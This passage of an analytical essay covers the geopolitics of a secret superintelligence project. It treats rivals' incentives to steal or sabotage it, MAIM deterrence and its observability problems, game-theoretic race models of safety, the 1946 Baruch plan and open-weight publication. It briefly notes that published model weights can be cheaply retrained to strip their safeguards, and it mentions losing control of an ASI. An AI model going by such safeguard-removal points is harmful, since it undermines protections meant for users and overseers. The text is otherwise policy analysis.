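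To make such attacks less likely to start a war, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also recommend that governments discuss what would provoke sabotage, inspect each other's data centres and build new ones far from cities so that a strike would kill fewer people. Hendrycks and Khoja add that developers should avoid fortifying their projects in ways that rivals might see as a drastic escalation. This only partly conflicts with the advice to reach level 5, because a developer could protect its weights from thieves and still leave its power supply exposed.

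### Why sabotage may be easier than theft

To steal an ASI, a rival has to get several terabytes of weights out without being stopped and then have enough computers to run them, whereas a saboteur only has to damage something the project cannot do without. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that the most advanced models require billions of dollars of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to bury easily. The supply chains for the best AI chips are also so fragile that powerful countries could block them for months or years.

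Some defences against theft do nothing to prevent sabotage. A strict limit on outgoing data might delay a thief for years, but an intruder could still ruin a training run in a moment by changing a few lines of code. Even a developer that keeps all intruders out of its network depends on power lines and chip suppliers that it does not control. A country with too few chips or engineers to use stolen weights could still sabotage a rival's project.

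Sabotage gains a rival only time. Suppose the developer is twelve months ahead and each successful act of sabotage delays it by three months while the rival keeps working. The rival needs four successes to draw level. If half its attempts fail, it will need eight attempts on average, and the developer will probably become more careful after the first. One successful theft of the weights could close the gap at once. A country with no serious AI programme would never draw level, so it would have to keep sabotaging for as long as it felt threatened.

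### Whether rivals could judge progress in time

MAIM requires governments to notice when a rival is getting close to ASI. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold gives four reasons to doubt that they could. Chips and data centres are poor measures of progress, because a better algorithm or training method may matter as much. A breakthrough might come too fast for spies to report it. Governments would have to watch many laboratories, some with several sites. Spying is itself provocative, because an agent who can monitor a rival's progress can also steal from it.

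Arnold's best example is DeepSeek's R1 model, which cost much less to develop than the leading American models. Senior American officials said its release in January 2025 surprised them. DeepSeek wanted people to know about R1, so a secret ASI could presumably surprise them even more. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* likewise questions the common assumption that great powers will recognise the critical threshold before someone reaches superintelligence.

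Governments could miss a real ASI project or attack a harmless one. Arnold imagines the United States seeing China stockpile advanced chips and concluding that it was about to overtake everyone, when it was really preparing a national cloud computing service. Such false alarms could be common even if the intelligence was quite good. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a rival is close to ASI. If it is, spies raise the alarm 90% of the time, and if it is not, they still raise it 10% of the time. The chance that an alarm is genuine is

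(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 32%

so about two alarms in three would be false. Now suppose that secrecy makes the spies' work harder, so that they notice only 50% of real projects and raise a false alarm 20% of the time. Only about 12% of alarms would then be genuine, and half of the real projects would go unnoticed. Arnold expects governments to mislead each other as well, by pretending to be further behind than they are.

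Fear of being attacked could add to the danger. If each side expects to be attacked once it seems close to ASI, each has a reason to attack first. A government that waits for better information may wait too long. Arnold thinks governments would lean towards attacking because missing a real threat would seem much worse than acting on a false one.

Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor information makes war more likely, but they blame the race to ASI rather than MAIM. Rivals would fear each other's projects even without a deterrence scheme, they argue, and MAIM at least includes inspections and talks to reduce the uncertainty. Their reply is fair with regard to inspections, but under MAIM governments would also prepare their attacks in advance, and a government with hackers already inside a rival's data centre can act on a false alarm much sooner than one without. The inspections are also the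 part of MAIM that a developer with a secret ASI would be least willing to accept.

Even a rival with good information might act too late. David Abecassis, another critic, argues that once AIs take over AI research, they might reach ASI within days or weeks, before rivals could react. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that in most forecasts this takes months or years. If Abecassis is right, a rival that waited until AIs took over the research would be too late to sabotage the project and probably too late to steal from it, so it would have to act earlier, on weaker evidence.

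### Red lines

A red line is an action that a country says it will respond to. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, argues that nuclear deterrence succeeds partly because its red line, a nuclear attack, is so clear. Progress towards ASI has no equally clear red line. *Refining MAIM*, from MIRI, an organisation that studies the dangers of superintelligence, includes clearly communicated red lines among the conditions for deterrence and finds that MAIM in its current form does not meet those conditions.

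Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM does have a red line, which they call an intelligence recursion. A country crosses it when a large number of AIs design the next generation of AI entirely on their own. They also deny that deterrence needs precise limits. American generals have suggested that they might answer a cyberattack with nuclear weapons if it were destructive enough, without saying exactly where that threshold lies. No one has yet taken down the American power grid with a cyberattack. Courts likewise enforce laws that use vague words like "reasonable".

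These examples are not very similar to AI research. Everyone would notice if the power grid failed, but outsiders would not notice when a laboratory's researchers stopped checking their AIs' decisions. The change might also be gradual, with people approving a smaller share of the work each month, so that even the laboratory could not say when it crossed the line. A vague threat can still deter a cautious developer, but it is less likely to deter one that thinks its work is hidden.

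### Whether the threat would deter anyone, and what it might start

In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) object that a country loses about as much by giving up its ASI programme as by having a rival destroy it, since it ends up without an ASI either way. The threat of sabotage therefore gives it little reason to stop. As an invented example, suppose an ASI would be worth $500 billion to a country and the programme costs $50 billion. The country should go ahead if it sees more than a 10% chance of avoiding sabotage, and a country that trusted in secrecy might well expect better odds.

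Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would be useful even against a country determined to race. That country would have to spend money on fortifying its data centres, leaving less for research, and it might avoid the methods most likely to provoke an attack. If it ignored every warning, other countries would at least know its intentions. They also think that few governments would race at all costs once they expected a strong response. Their argument about determined countries is more convincing than their claim that few governments would be so determined, but it describes a way to slow a rival down, which is a more modest aim than deterring it.

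Rehman and colleagues also worry that a country might attack too early because it had misjudged a rival's progress, and they call the threat of sabotage unilateral and coercive. Hendrycks and Khoja regard the country that tries to dominate all the others as the aggressor, and sabotaging it as self-defence. They expect international opinion to accept this view as governments grasp what ASI could do. The developer's government might not accept it, and whether a war followed would depend on how that government reacted to an attack.

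Wildeford and his co-author Oscar Delaney object that a developer may not be able to tell who attacked it. Hendrycks and Khoja say that this does not matter, because the risk of sabotage can deter a country even if it does not know who would be responsible. This is in some tension with their view that countries should use the milder attacks to signal growing alarm, since an anonymous attack cannot do that very well. A developer whose training run mysteriously failed might blame a software bug or retaliate against the wrong country.

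### Steal or sabotage

Sabotage belongs in the same kind of calculation as theft. Trying to steal is worth pV − c − dL, as before. Trying to sabotage is worth roughly

sB − k − eE

where s is the chance that the sabotage succeeds, B the value of the resulting delay, k the cost, e the chance that it starts a war and E the loss from that war. Suppose a state values a stolen ASI at $500 billion and a delay at $100 billion, and that either operation would cost $1 billion. Sabotage has a 50% chance of success, a war would cost $1 trillion, and the state expects no punishment for theft.

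| Chance that a theft succeeds | Expected gain from trying to steal | Sabotage is better if the chance of war is |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $49 billion | Never |
| 5% | $24 billion | Below 2.5% |
| 2% | $9 billion | Below 4% |
| 0.2% | $0 | Below 4.9% |

Better security against theft makes sabotage the better choice over a wider range of war risks. If sabotage has a 3% chance of starting a war, this state tries to steal when theft has a 5% chance of success but turns to sabotage when that chance falls to 2%. If the chance of war is 6%, sabotage is worse than doing nothing, and better security reduces the gain from theft until the state stops trying to steal. A developer that wants to prevent both theft and sabotage therefore needs good security and a government that rivals believe would retaliate.

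In practice, a state can combine theft and sabotage, either by stealing first and sabotaging later or by using the same intruder for both. Countries also value the two differently, and one that is far behind may value delaying its rivals more than stealing a training method. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might even prefer outright war if it lost hope of either stealing its rivals' best models or disrupting their work.

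### Bargain or do nothing

A rival might also offer to stop its own work if the developer stops too. Katzke and Futerman describe ASI as a trust dilemma, a situation in which each side would rather hold back than race, as long as it believes the other will hold back. In their example each country gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 point if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 points and the other gets 0. Let q be the chance that the other country holds back. Holding back is then worth 10q, while racing is worth 2q + (1 − q), so a country should hold back when

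10q > 1 + q

which means that q only has to be more than 1/9, or about 11%. With these numbers even imperfect inspections would be enough to make an agreement work.

But the result depends on the low value given to winning the race. If racing alone were worth 12 points instead of 2, each country would do better by racing, whatever the other did. This would be a prisoner's dilemma. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) also starts from a prisoner's dilemma to model the United States and China. Both countries would grow fastest if they cooperated, yet each has a reason to sabotage the other. Adding powerful new weapons or the possibility of a first strike makes the rivalry worse. Cooperation becomes possible when the model includes dangers that threaten both countries, such as losing control of the AI.

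The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether having the only ASI would be a prize or a danger to its owner. Katzke and Futerman think it would be very dangerous, because the owner might lose control of the ASI or a few people might use it to seize power at home. Even so, they give an example in which the United States would rationally build an ASI despite a 10% chance of losing control of it, because it saw a 20% chance that China would otherwise build one. In that example, the United States would prefer to hold back only if an agreement reduced the chance of China building one to below 10%.

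CNAS (2026), an American security think tank, reports that the prospects for diplomacy on AI improved after the American and Chinese leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. But inspectors checking compliance with an agreement could learn secrets, so a government with a large lead might prefer to keep them out.

Doing nothing is reasonable for a rival that does not know about the ASI, doubts that it matters much or expects to have its own soon. Governments could give other rivals reason to do nothing too. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose reducing the danger of conflict by making the AI industry more resilient, drawing on the measures that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*,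 Mazarr favours mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience over threats of preventive war. A country confident that it could survive a rival's breakthrough would have less reason to steal or attack. Probably no country could be that resilient against an ASI that gave a decisive advantage, but a rival might not be sure that the ASI would give one.

Even a rival that had ruled out theft would probably spy on the developer, because it would need information to choose a target for sabotage, check that an agreement was working, or be confident that it could safely wait. Hendrycks and Khoja note that intelligence services routinely spy on rivals' AI. An agent sent only to find out how advanced the ASI was might also come across the training method, and would very likely take it.

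## Models of a race: what secrecy and theft do to safety

A theft could make an ASI more dangerous even if the thief never gets to use it, because a developer with a smaller lead has less time to spend on safety. Researchers have built several mathematical models of this pressure, but the results don't settle whether secrecy helps. Rivals who can't see how close the race is may have less reason to cut corners, but they find it harder to trust each other to slow down.

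### A race in which caution costs points

In the best-known model, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is

c − s

and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team gets 1 point if its own AI works, nothing if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI works. The number e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

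The size of µ determines how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. A team can gain at most one point by abandoning all precautions. If µ is 10, that is usually too little to overtake a better team, but if µ is 0.1, even the worst team can win by being slightly more reckless than the others.

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the teams reach a Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own safety level. They calculate the risk of disaster under three different assumptions about what the teams know.

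| Whose capability each team knows | Risk if µ is small | Risk if µ is larger |
|---|---|---|
| No one's | 1 − µ/(en), if µ < en | 0 |
| Only its own | 1 − µn/((n + 1)(en − e + 1)), if µ < en − e + 1 | (en − e + 1)^n / ((n + 1)µ^n) |
| Everyone's | 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)), if µ < e | 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)) + (µ − e)^(n+1) / (e(n + 1)µ^n) |

With two teams and e = 1, the risks are:

| Whose capability each team knows | µ = 1 | µ = 2 | µ = 4 |
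|---|---|---|---|
| No one's | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| Only its own | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/12 |
| Everyone's | 2/3 | 5/12 | 11/48 |

A team that doesn't know any team's capability, including its own, has to choose its safety level based on average outcomes. If it lowers its safety by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by µ, and winning is worth se more to it than losing. But it would have won anyway in one case out of n, and in those cases it has made its own AI more dangerous without any benefit. The two effects balance when se/µ = 1/n, which gives s = µ/(en). For two teams with µ = 1 and e = 1, the safety level is one half.

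A team that knows only its own capability can set its safety level accordingly. In the two-team example, it chooses a level equal to half its capability, up to the maximum of 1. A weak team expects to lose, so it has little to fear from the dangers of its own AI and takes more risks to improve its chances.

If everyone knows everything, only the gap between the two best teams matters. The second team would cut its safety to as little as 1 − e times the leader's before it preferred to let the leader win. To stay ahead of such a rival, the leader can afford a safety level of at most

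s = Δ/e

where Δ is its lead in capability. At e = 1 the second team would give up all precautions, so the leader's safety can be no greater than its lead.

Knowing more can therefore be worse, because close races are more common than races in which everyone is weak. At µ = 4 and e = 1, teams that know only their own capability run a risk of disaster only if both capabilities are below 2, which happens 25% of the time. Teams that know both capabilities run a risk whenever they are within one point of each other, which happens 44% of the time. This result depends on the teams being bitter rivals. If e is 0.5 and µ is 1, knowing everyone's capability lowers the risk from about 56% to 42%.

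### Adding a theft

Armstrong and colleagues did not model theft, but their formula for teams that know each other's capabilities can illustrate its effect. Suppose e = 1 and the developer leads by 0.6. It chooses a safety level of 0.6, so the risk of disaster is 40%. A rival then steals a training method that cuts the lead to 0.1. The developer has to lower its safety level to 0.1 to stay ahead, and the risk rises to 90%.

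Lower enmity would reduce the risk more before the theft than after it. At an enmity of e = 0.5, a lead of 0.6 is enough for complete safety, but a lead of 0.1 allows a safety level of only 0.2, so the theft raises the risk from zero to 80%.

Now suppose that e is 1 again but the developer does not notice the theft. It keeps its safety level at 0.6, and the thief can overtake it with a safety level just under 0.5. The thief then wins, and the risk is slightly above 50%. The other 40 percentage points of risk in the earlier case arise because the developer discovers the theft and abandons most of its precautions. By its own standards, the developer would still be right to do so, since at e = 1 it gets nothing from losing and a 10% chance of success is better than nothing.

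A theft can also bring in a competitor that would otherwise have stayed out. At µ = 1 and e = 1, adding a third team raises the risk from 67% to 75% if the teams know everyone's capability, and by the same amount if they know only their own.

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of how states use risky technologies, suggests another way theft could matter. In the model, if the states are only moderately hostile, the one behind uses the technology before it is safe only if it catches up with the leader. A theft could let it catch up. A very hostile state might use the unsafe technology even while behind, in which case the theft would change less.

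### When a small lead does not guarantee victory

In Armstrong's model, a team that is ahead by the smallest margin always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, allow for luck. Two states compete, and the state with score k₁ beats the state with score k₂ with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−m(k₁ − k₂)))

The number m is the decisiveness of the race. A state that is 0.2 points ahead wins 55% of the time if m is 1, 73% if m is 5 and 98% if m is 20. As m grows without limit, the model turns into Armstrong's.

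Luck makes the race safer in most cases, because a state gains less by cutting corners if it may lose anyway. Luck also changes the effect of openness. Two states that learn each other's capabilities may compete less hard if they find they are far apart, or drop their precautions if they find they are close. In a simulation with µ = 1.44 and enmity of 0.9, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that open knowledge is safer than private knowledge when m is below about 6. As luck becomes more important, evenly matched states that know each other's capabilities become more careful faster than states that know only their own.

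Emery-Xu and colleagues think that races become more decisive as research advances. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries were still publishing. By 1942 the British and American governments were much surer of what a bomb required. If AI follows the same course, openness about capabilities would do the most good while ASI is still far off, and secrecy would be safer near the end. But a rival that suspected the developer's progress would also have the most reason to steal near the end.

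Their historical cases include successes and failures of secrecy. South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret and did not set off a race with its rivals. But when the Soviet Union hid its small number of long-range missiles, the US Air Force estimated that the Soviets might have hundreds by 1959, and the Americans raced to catch up. In 1961 the Americans learned that the Soviets had 4 missiles to their own 40. This case is a weaker argument for openness than it seems, because the Americans were also responding to Nikita Khrushchev's false boast that Soviet factories were "turning out missiles like sausages".

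States that find they are far behind may not give up either. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose unsafe development more often when they were behind, and they also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. People playing an experimental game have much less at stake than governments, but the result gives reason to doubt that news of a large lead would reliably calm a rival.

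A spy who only reports on the developer's progress can turn private knowledge into open knowledge without adding to the rival's capabilities. This could make a race with low m safer if the report showed a wide gap. A thief who takes the method or the weights also closes the gap. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that risk rises further if the loser's precautions matter as well as the winner's, because each state bears the burden of its own caution but shares the benefit. Both sides' precautions would matter if a thief ran a stolen ASI alongside the developer's.

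### Whether rivals can agree to slow down

The teams in these models choose their safety level once. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let two firms change speed at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. A disaster becomes possible when the leading firm's AI gets ahead of safety research. The firms can keep each other to a safe pace if each threatens to race as soon as the other does, but the threat is useless until cheating becomes visible. If safety research advances at a fraction g of the maximum speed of AI development, and a firm can hide its progress for a time L, it can build a secret lead of

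L(1 − g)

With g at one half and progress hidden for a year, the lead equals six months of full-speed work. Whether this breaks the agreement depends on the risk of disaster. When the risk is low, the firms race even if they can see each other's progress almost at once. When it is high enough, they can keep to a safe pace however long the delay. At intermediate levels of risk, they can do so only if the delay is short. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators working inside the firms could shorten the delay by revealing progress before a product comes out.

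This conflicts less with Armstrong's result than it seems. His teams have no agreement to enforce, so they use what they learn to work out how much safety they can sacrifice, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms use it to catch cheating. A developer that hides an ASI may therefore avoid provoking a close race but still remove its rivals' reasons for restraint. Spies could partly restore those reasons by revealing that the developer was racing, although they might also steal its methods.

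Detecting sooner that a rival has stopped racing does not always help. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026), firms that stop cannot restart. If detection is too slow, both firms may race forever, which makes an eventual disaster certain. But when each firm only moderately trusts the other to be rational, faster detection can tempt both to wait for the other to stop first. Making detection even faster removes this problem.

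A developer might also keep quiet about dangers it has discovered. Haotian Ding's *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (2026) models this choice, with Claude Mythos Preview as its main example. A laboratory with proof of a danger can warn the people who defend against it, but the warning may also lead a rival to conclude that the laboratory is ahead and speed up. In the model, the most advanced laboratories have the most to lose from this, so they stay silent more often.

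In an invented example, a warning is worth 3 to a laboratory. If a rival speeds up, the payoff falls by 4 for an advanced laboratory and by 2 for a less advanced one. Preparing a warning lowers the payoff by an amount equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10. Of the laboratories that find a danger, 60% are advanced, and the rival speeds up only if it thinks there is at least a 40% chance that the laboratory giving the warning is advanced. In equilibrium, the rival speeds up after 54% of warnings. Advanced laboratories give warnings 9% of the time and less advanced ones 19%. A reward that raised the value of a warning to 4 would increase these figures to 11% and 26%, but the rival would then speed up after 71% of warnings. Haotian Ding finds that a confidential channel for some warnings can make public warnings less likely to provoke the rival.

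### RAND's models of the race to general AI

Two papers from RAND treat the race to AGI as a game between two countries. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, give each country a choice between normal and accelerated development. The country that builds AGI first gets A and the other gets B. If either accelerates, both pay c for the extra danger. A country that does not accelerate while its rival does still comes first with probability x, which is less than one half. Each country will accelerate whatever the other does if

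(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

If c is larger than the left side, the race becomes a trust dilemma like Katzke and Futerman's, in which both countries can hold back if each expects the other to. If A is 100, B is 40 and x is 20%, the left side is 18. The countries then race if each loses 10 from the danger, but can hold back if each loses 25.

The value of B could change if theft is possible. Abraham and colleagues mention that the second country might benefit from the first one's work, but leave this for later research. Suppose, in the example, that a country that came second could expect to steal enough to raise B to 80. The left side then falls to 6, and a cost of 10 is now enough to let both countries hold back. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) makes a similar point about the gains from racing, arguing that theft of the weights, or even a less ambitious operation, could wipe out much of a country's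 lead.

Theft can therefore help or harm safety, depending on when it enters the race. If both countries expect theft before the race starts, winning is worth less, so they have less reason to race. If theft happens near the end, as in the extension of Armstrong's model, it removes the lead that would have let the developer be careful. Good security protects the leader's time for safety work, but it also makes winning more valuable, which gives both countries more reason to race.

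Abraham and colleagues also consider a game with many rounds, where AGI may arrive in any round. With a cost of 10, each country can gain 8 points by accelerating. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, careful development has to earn only about 0.9 points more per round than accelerating to keep both countries cautious. If the chance is 50%, it has to earn 8 points more. Rumours that a secret project is nearly finished would therefore make restraint much harder. In one version, if either country accelerates, the other responds by accelerating in every later round, so each needs a way to find out what the other is doing.

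Repeating the game makes the rivalry worse in Root's model, where the two countries can also sabotage each other. In the model by Abraham and colleagues, repetition can help if the countries profit enough from careful development along the way.

### How fear of spying affects research

None of these race models includes theft. Chen and colleagues' model of spying between firms does, although it has no disasters. Firm A is looking for a breakthrough that may be impossible, and gets more pessimistic the longer it works without success. Firm B cannot make the breakthrough, but it can pay at the start for a chance to infiltrate A and see everything A discovers. A gives up when its estimate of the chance that the breakthrough is possible falls to

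k / (ηV)

where k is the cost of research per unit of time, η is how quickly the research would succeed if the breakthrough were possible, and V is what the breakthrough would be worth to A. V is lower if B has infiltrated A, because A would then have to race B to turn the breakthrough into a product.

The table uses the values from one of Chen and colleagues' examples, with a prize of 2 for the first firm to finish the product. A initially estimates a 50% chance that the breakthrough is possible.

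| Chance of infiltration, as A sees it | A gives up when its estimate falls to | Longest time A would search, compared with no spying |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 32% | 100% |
| 50% | 38% | 64% |
| 100% | 47% | 14% |

A cannot detect the infiltration, so it will cut its research short on suspicion alone. B spends less on spying if it expects A to stop early. A developer that kept its work secret but doubted its own security might likewise invest less in that work, even if nobody was spying.

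This would slow the race, but probably not by much for a prize as large as ASI. If the prize is 100 instead of 2, A gives up at an estimate of 0.6% without spying and 0.9% when it is certain of being infiltrated, so it would carry on for a very long time in either case.

In another version, B can break in only once and sees only what A has at that moment. B chooses a random moment within a certain period, because A could prepare for a break-in that always came at the same time. A works at full speed before and after that period and more slowly during it. The break-in therefore delays A's research without reducing the total.

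Chen and colleagues also find that A searches longer if an independent hacker does the spying instead of B. The hacker sells to whichever firm offers more, and A can pay for silence. They assume that the hacker keeps the bargain and sells only once, which is doubtful for model weights because a thief could copy them and sell to several buyers. A could instead buy B, but it would have to know which rival was likely to spy, and a developer could hardly buy a foreign government.

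### What the models leave out

Most of the models leave out sabotage, though Root's includes it. In Armstrong's model, a saboteur who set the developer back by 0.5 would have the same effect as the thief who cut its lead from 0.6 to 0.1. A team too far behind to win by cutting corners could therefore still make the leader less safe by sabotaging it.

The models also largely leave out lying about progress. In Emery-Xu's model, states either know a rival's true capability or do not, and in Haotian Ding's, laboratories can stay silent but cannot invent a danger. A real developer could understate its progress to discourage theft, or exaggerate it to try to make rivals give up, though exaggeration can backfire badly, as Khrushchev's boast did.

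Finally, a developer may not know that it leads. Even when Armstrong's teams know only their own capability, they know the range from which their rivals' capabilities are drawn. A developer of a secret ASI might know less, because its rivals could be hiding systems too. In the example with e = 1, a developer that led by 0.6 but believed its lead was 0.1 would accept a 90% risk of disaster when 40% would have been enough to win. The United States made a similar mistake in the Second World War. It kept up its pace partly for fear of a German bomb, and Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing to help if he had known that Germany would fail. To avoid this mistake, a developer would need to know what its rivals had, and if they kept their work secret, it too would have a reason to spy.

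## Sharing instead of hiding: the 1946 atomic plan, open weights and shared access

A developer could give its rivals less reason to spy by sharing its ASI with them. The United States tried something similar in 1946, when it offered to put atomic energy under international control, but the Soviet Union refused and kept building its own bomb. Some AI companies now publish their models' weights, so nobody needs to steal them, but publication also helps criminals who could never have stolen them. Sharing would probably satisfy rivals that mainly want an ASI's benefits, but it is less likely to satisfy a state that fears the developer's power and doubts its promises.

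### What a developer can share

Much of the argument about openness comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who warned in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) that publishing code and research would narrow the gaps between competitors in the race to superintelligence. Laboratories with the same algorithms would differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them would be near the front. The leader might then be unable to spend an extra six months making its ASI safe, or to accept a safe ASI that ran a hundred times slower than an unsafe one.

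Bostrom also saw advantages in openness. A small group finds it harder to keep the benefits of AI for itself, and laboratories that expect a share of those benefits even if they lose the race have less reason to put speed before safety. He favoured sharing safety techniques in almost any case, but thought sharing code and algorithms became riskier as superintelligence got closer.

To a rival deciding whether to steal, it matters which of five things the developer shares.

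| What the developer shares | What the rival gets | What it would still have to steal |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Its own copy of the ASI | The training method and any newer version |
| Use | Answers, until the developer cuts it off | The weights and the method |
| Benefits | Money, medicines or other products | The ASI itself |
| Knowledge of capability | Proof of what the ASI can do | The ASI itself |
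| Control | A vote on what the ASI does | A copy it could run alone |

A laboratory could also be open at first and close later, when superintelligence was near. Bostrom pointed out that if a laboratory can go back on its openness, nobody can treat that openness as a promise to share the final result.

### The American offer of 1946

The United States had the same difficulty making its promises believable. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who oversaw American atomic research during the war, expected the American and British lead to last no more than three or four years, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. Their estimate was much closer than General Groves's forecasts of up to 20 years. They believed that once the lead ended, only international agreements could prevent secret research and surprise attacks.

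Five consultants to the State Department turned this idea into a plan in March 1946. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report, proposed an international Atomic Development Authority. Once the plan was fully working, no country would own atomic bombs, the material for them or the plants that made it. The Authority would spread its plants around the world, so if one country seized the plants on its territory, the others would be warned and could take over the plants on theirs.

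In *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, reproduced by Atomic Archive, the consultants paid close attention to the order of the steps. The Authority would first take control of raw materials such as uranium. The United States would release its knowledge in stages, beginning with the theory that negotiators needed and leaving weapons research until much later. The consultants thought the theory might save a rival a year or so, or no time at all. American plants and stockpiles would stay in the United States during the transition, so if the plan broke down, the country would still be "in a favorable position with regard to atomic weapons".

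Bernard Baruch, the American representative, presented a stricter version to the United Nations on 14 June. In his speech (Atomic Archive, *The Baruch Plan*, 1946), he demanded swift punishment for any country that broke the rules, with no veto for the great powers. The United States would stop making bombs, dispose of its existing ones and hand over all its know-how only when the controls and punishments were working. Time reported that other delegates privately called the veto clause "unrealistic".

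Within days, the Soviet representative, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Smith, an American diplomat, reported by telegram that Gromyko wanted an agreement to ban atomic weapons and destroy existing stocks. The United States would have had to give up its bombs before it could be sure nobody else was making any. It refused, partly because it had sent most of its soldiers home while Soviet troops remained in Europe.

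On 30 December the UN's Atomic Energy Commission adopted Baruch's principles by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, according to a newspaper report in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) concludes from this period that radical schemes for international control can win broad support. But this scheme could not work without the Soviet Union, which refused to give up its veto and objected that the plan did not prohibit the bomb. OSTI, the US Energy Department's information office, describes the plan as a dead letter by early 1947. The Soviet Union had continued its crash programme to build a bomb throughout the talks, and the United States had kept expanding its arsenal.

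A fairer order of steps might not have saved the plan. Documents in the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily believe that an agreement was possible or even desirable. The staged release of American knowledge also gave the Soviets little reason to agree, because their spies had already delivered the design of the plutonium bomb.

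### Promises from the side that is ahead

Baruch told the UN that a country giving up a winning weapon needs "more than words to reassure it". The Soviet Union could have said the same about giving up its attempt to build one. Under his plan, the Americans would have kept their bombs until the controls worked. This would have protected them if the Soviets cheated, but the Soviets would have had to trust them for years. Similarly, a developer that promised to share its ASI would be safer the longer it kept its lead, but its rivals would have less reason to believe the promise.

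The earlier formula for the value of a theft can include this distrust. Let S be the value of the share that the developer promises and t the chance, in the rival's judgement, that it keeps the promise. The rival's best lawful alternative is then worth tS, and since an offer to share reveals that the ASI exists,

V = W − tS

The table uses the earlier invented figures of $50 billion for W and $1 billion for the cost of a spying operation, and an assumed value of $45 billion for the promised share.

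| Chance that the developer keeps its promise | Value of a theft | Break-even chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $5 billion | 20% |
| 80% | $14 billion | 7.1% |
| 50% | $27.5 billion | 3.6% |
| 20% | $41 billion | 2.4% |

A promise to share that the rival mostly disbelieves deters theft hardly better than no promise, in which case stealing was worthwhile once the chance of success passed 2%. The promise can even be worse than silence, because it removes any doubt that the ASI exists. A rival that barely suspected its existence needed a 20% chance of success to make stealing worthwhile.

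A developer can make its promise more believable by handing something over early. Bostrom suggests that competing developers own shares in one another or set up joint research ventures, so that each gains if another succeeds. This could satisfy a company that mainly wants money, or a country that mainly wants medicines and economic growth. It would do less to reassure a state that fears for its independence, because a developer with a decisive advantage could stop paying at any time. The developer would also risk financing a rival's ASI programme.

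### Publishing the weights

A developer that has promised to share its model cannot take it back after publishing the weights. Rivals would have no reason to steal the published model, although they might still want its training method or the developer's next model. Rivals without enough computers would have the weights but could not run them. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) gives the example of Kimi K3, whose weights Moonshot published on 27 July 2026, eleven days after announcing the model. Moonshot recommends running it on at least 64 AI chips.

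A developer cannot undo publication if it turns out to be a mistake. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) explain that users can cheaply retrain a published model to remove its safeguards, and sometimes weaken them by accident while adapting it for a harmless purpose. Licence terms are a poor substitute for these safeguards. Chinese researchers allegedly used Meta's open models for military purposes although the licence forbade it. Özcan and colleagues want developers to publish a model only when there is credible evidence that they can manage the risks. It is hard to imagine what evidence would be enough for an ASI that could overpower a country's military.

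The leading developer also has the least reason to publish. Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel (2026), in *Why Open Source?*, model a winner-takes-all race in which each team wants to maximise its own progress minus that of its best competitor. A team that publishes its model benefits from outsiders' improvements and a better reputation, but its competitors learn from the model too. It should publish only if it gains more than its best competitor does.

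Suppose publishing a model is worth 3 points to any team. If the leader publishes, the runner-up learns enough to gain 8 points, so the leader loses 5 points relative to the runner-up. If the runner-up publishes, the leader gains only 1 point because it already knows most of what is in the model, so the runner-up gains 2 points relative to the leader. This may help explain why several Chinese companies publish strong models while the leading American companies keep their best ones closed.

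Mladenovic and colleagues leave out theft, which would make publishing less costly. If the leader believes there is a chance p that the runner-up will steal the model anyway, publishing gives the runner-up only 8(1 − p) extra points on average. The leader should then publish when

3 > 8(1 − p)

which means that p is above 62.5%. That is a very pessimistic view of its own security, and a developer that held it would probably do better to improve the security first.

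### Who gains from publication

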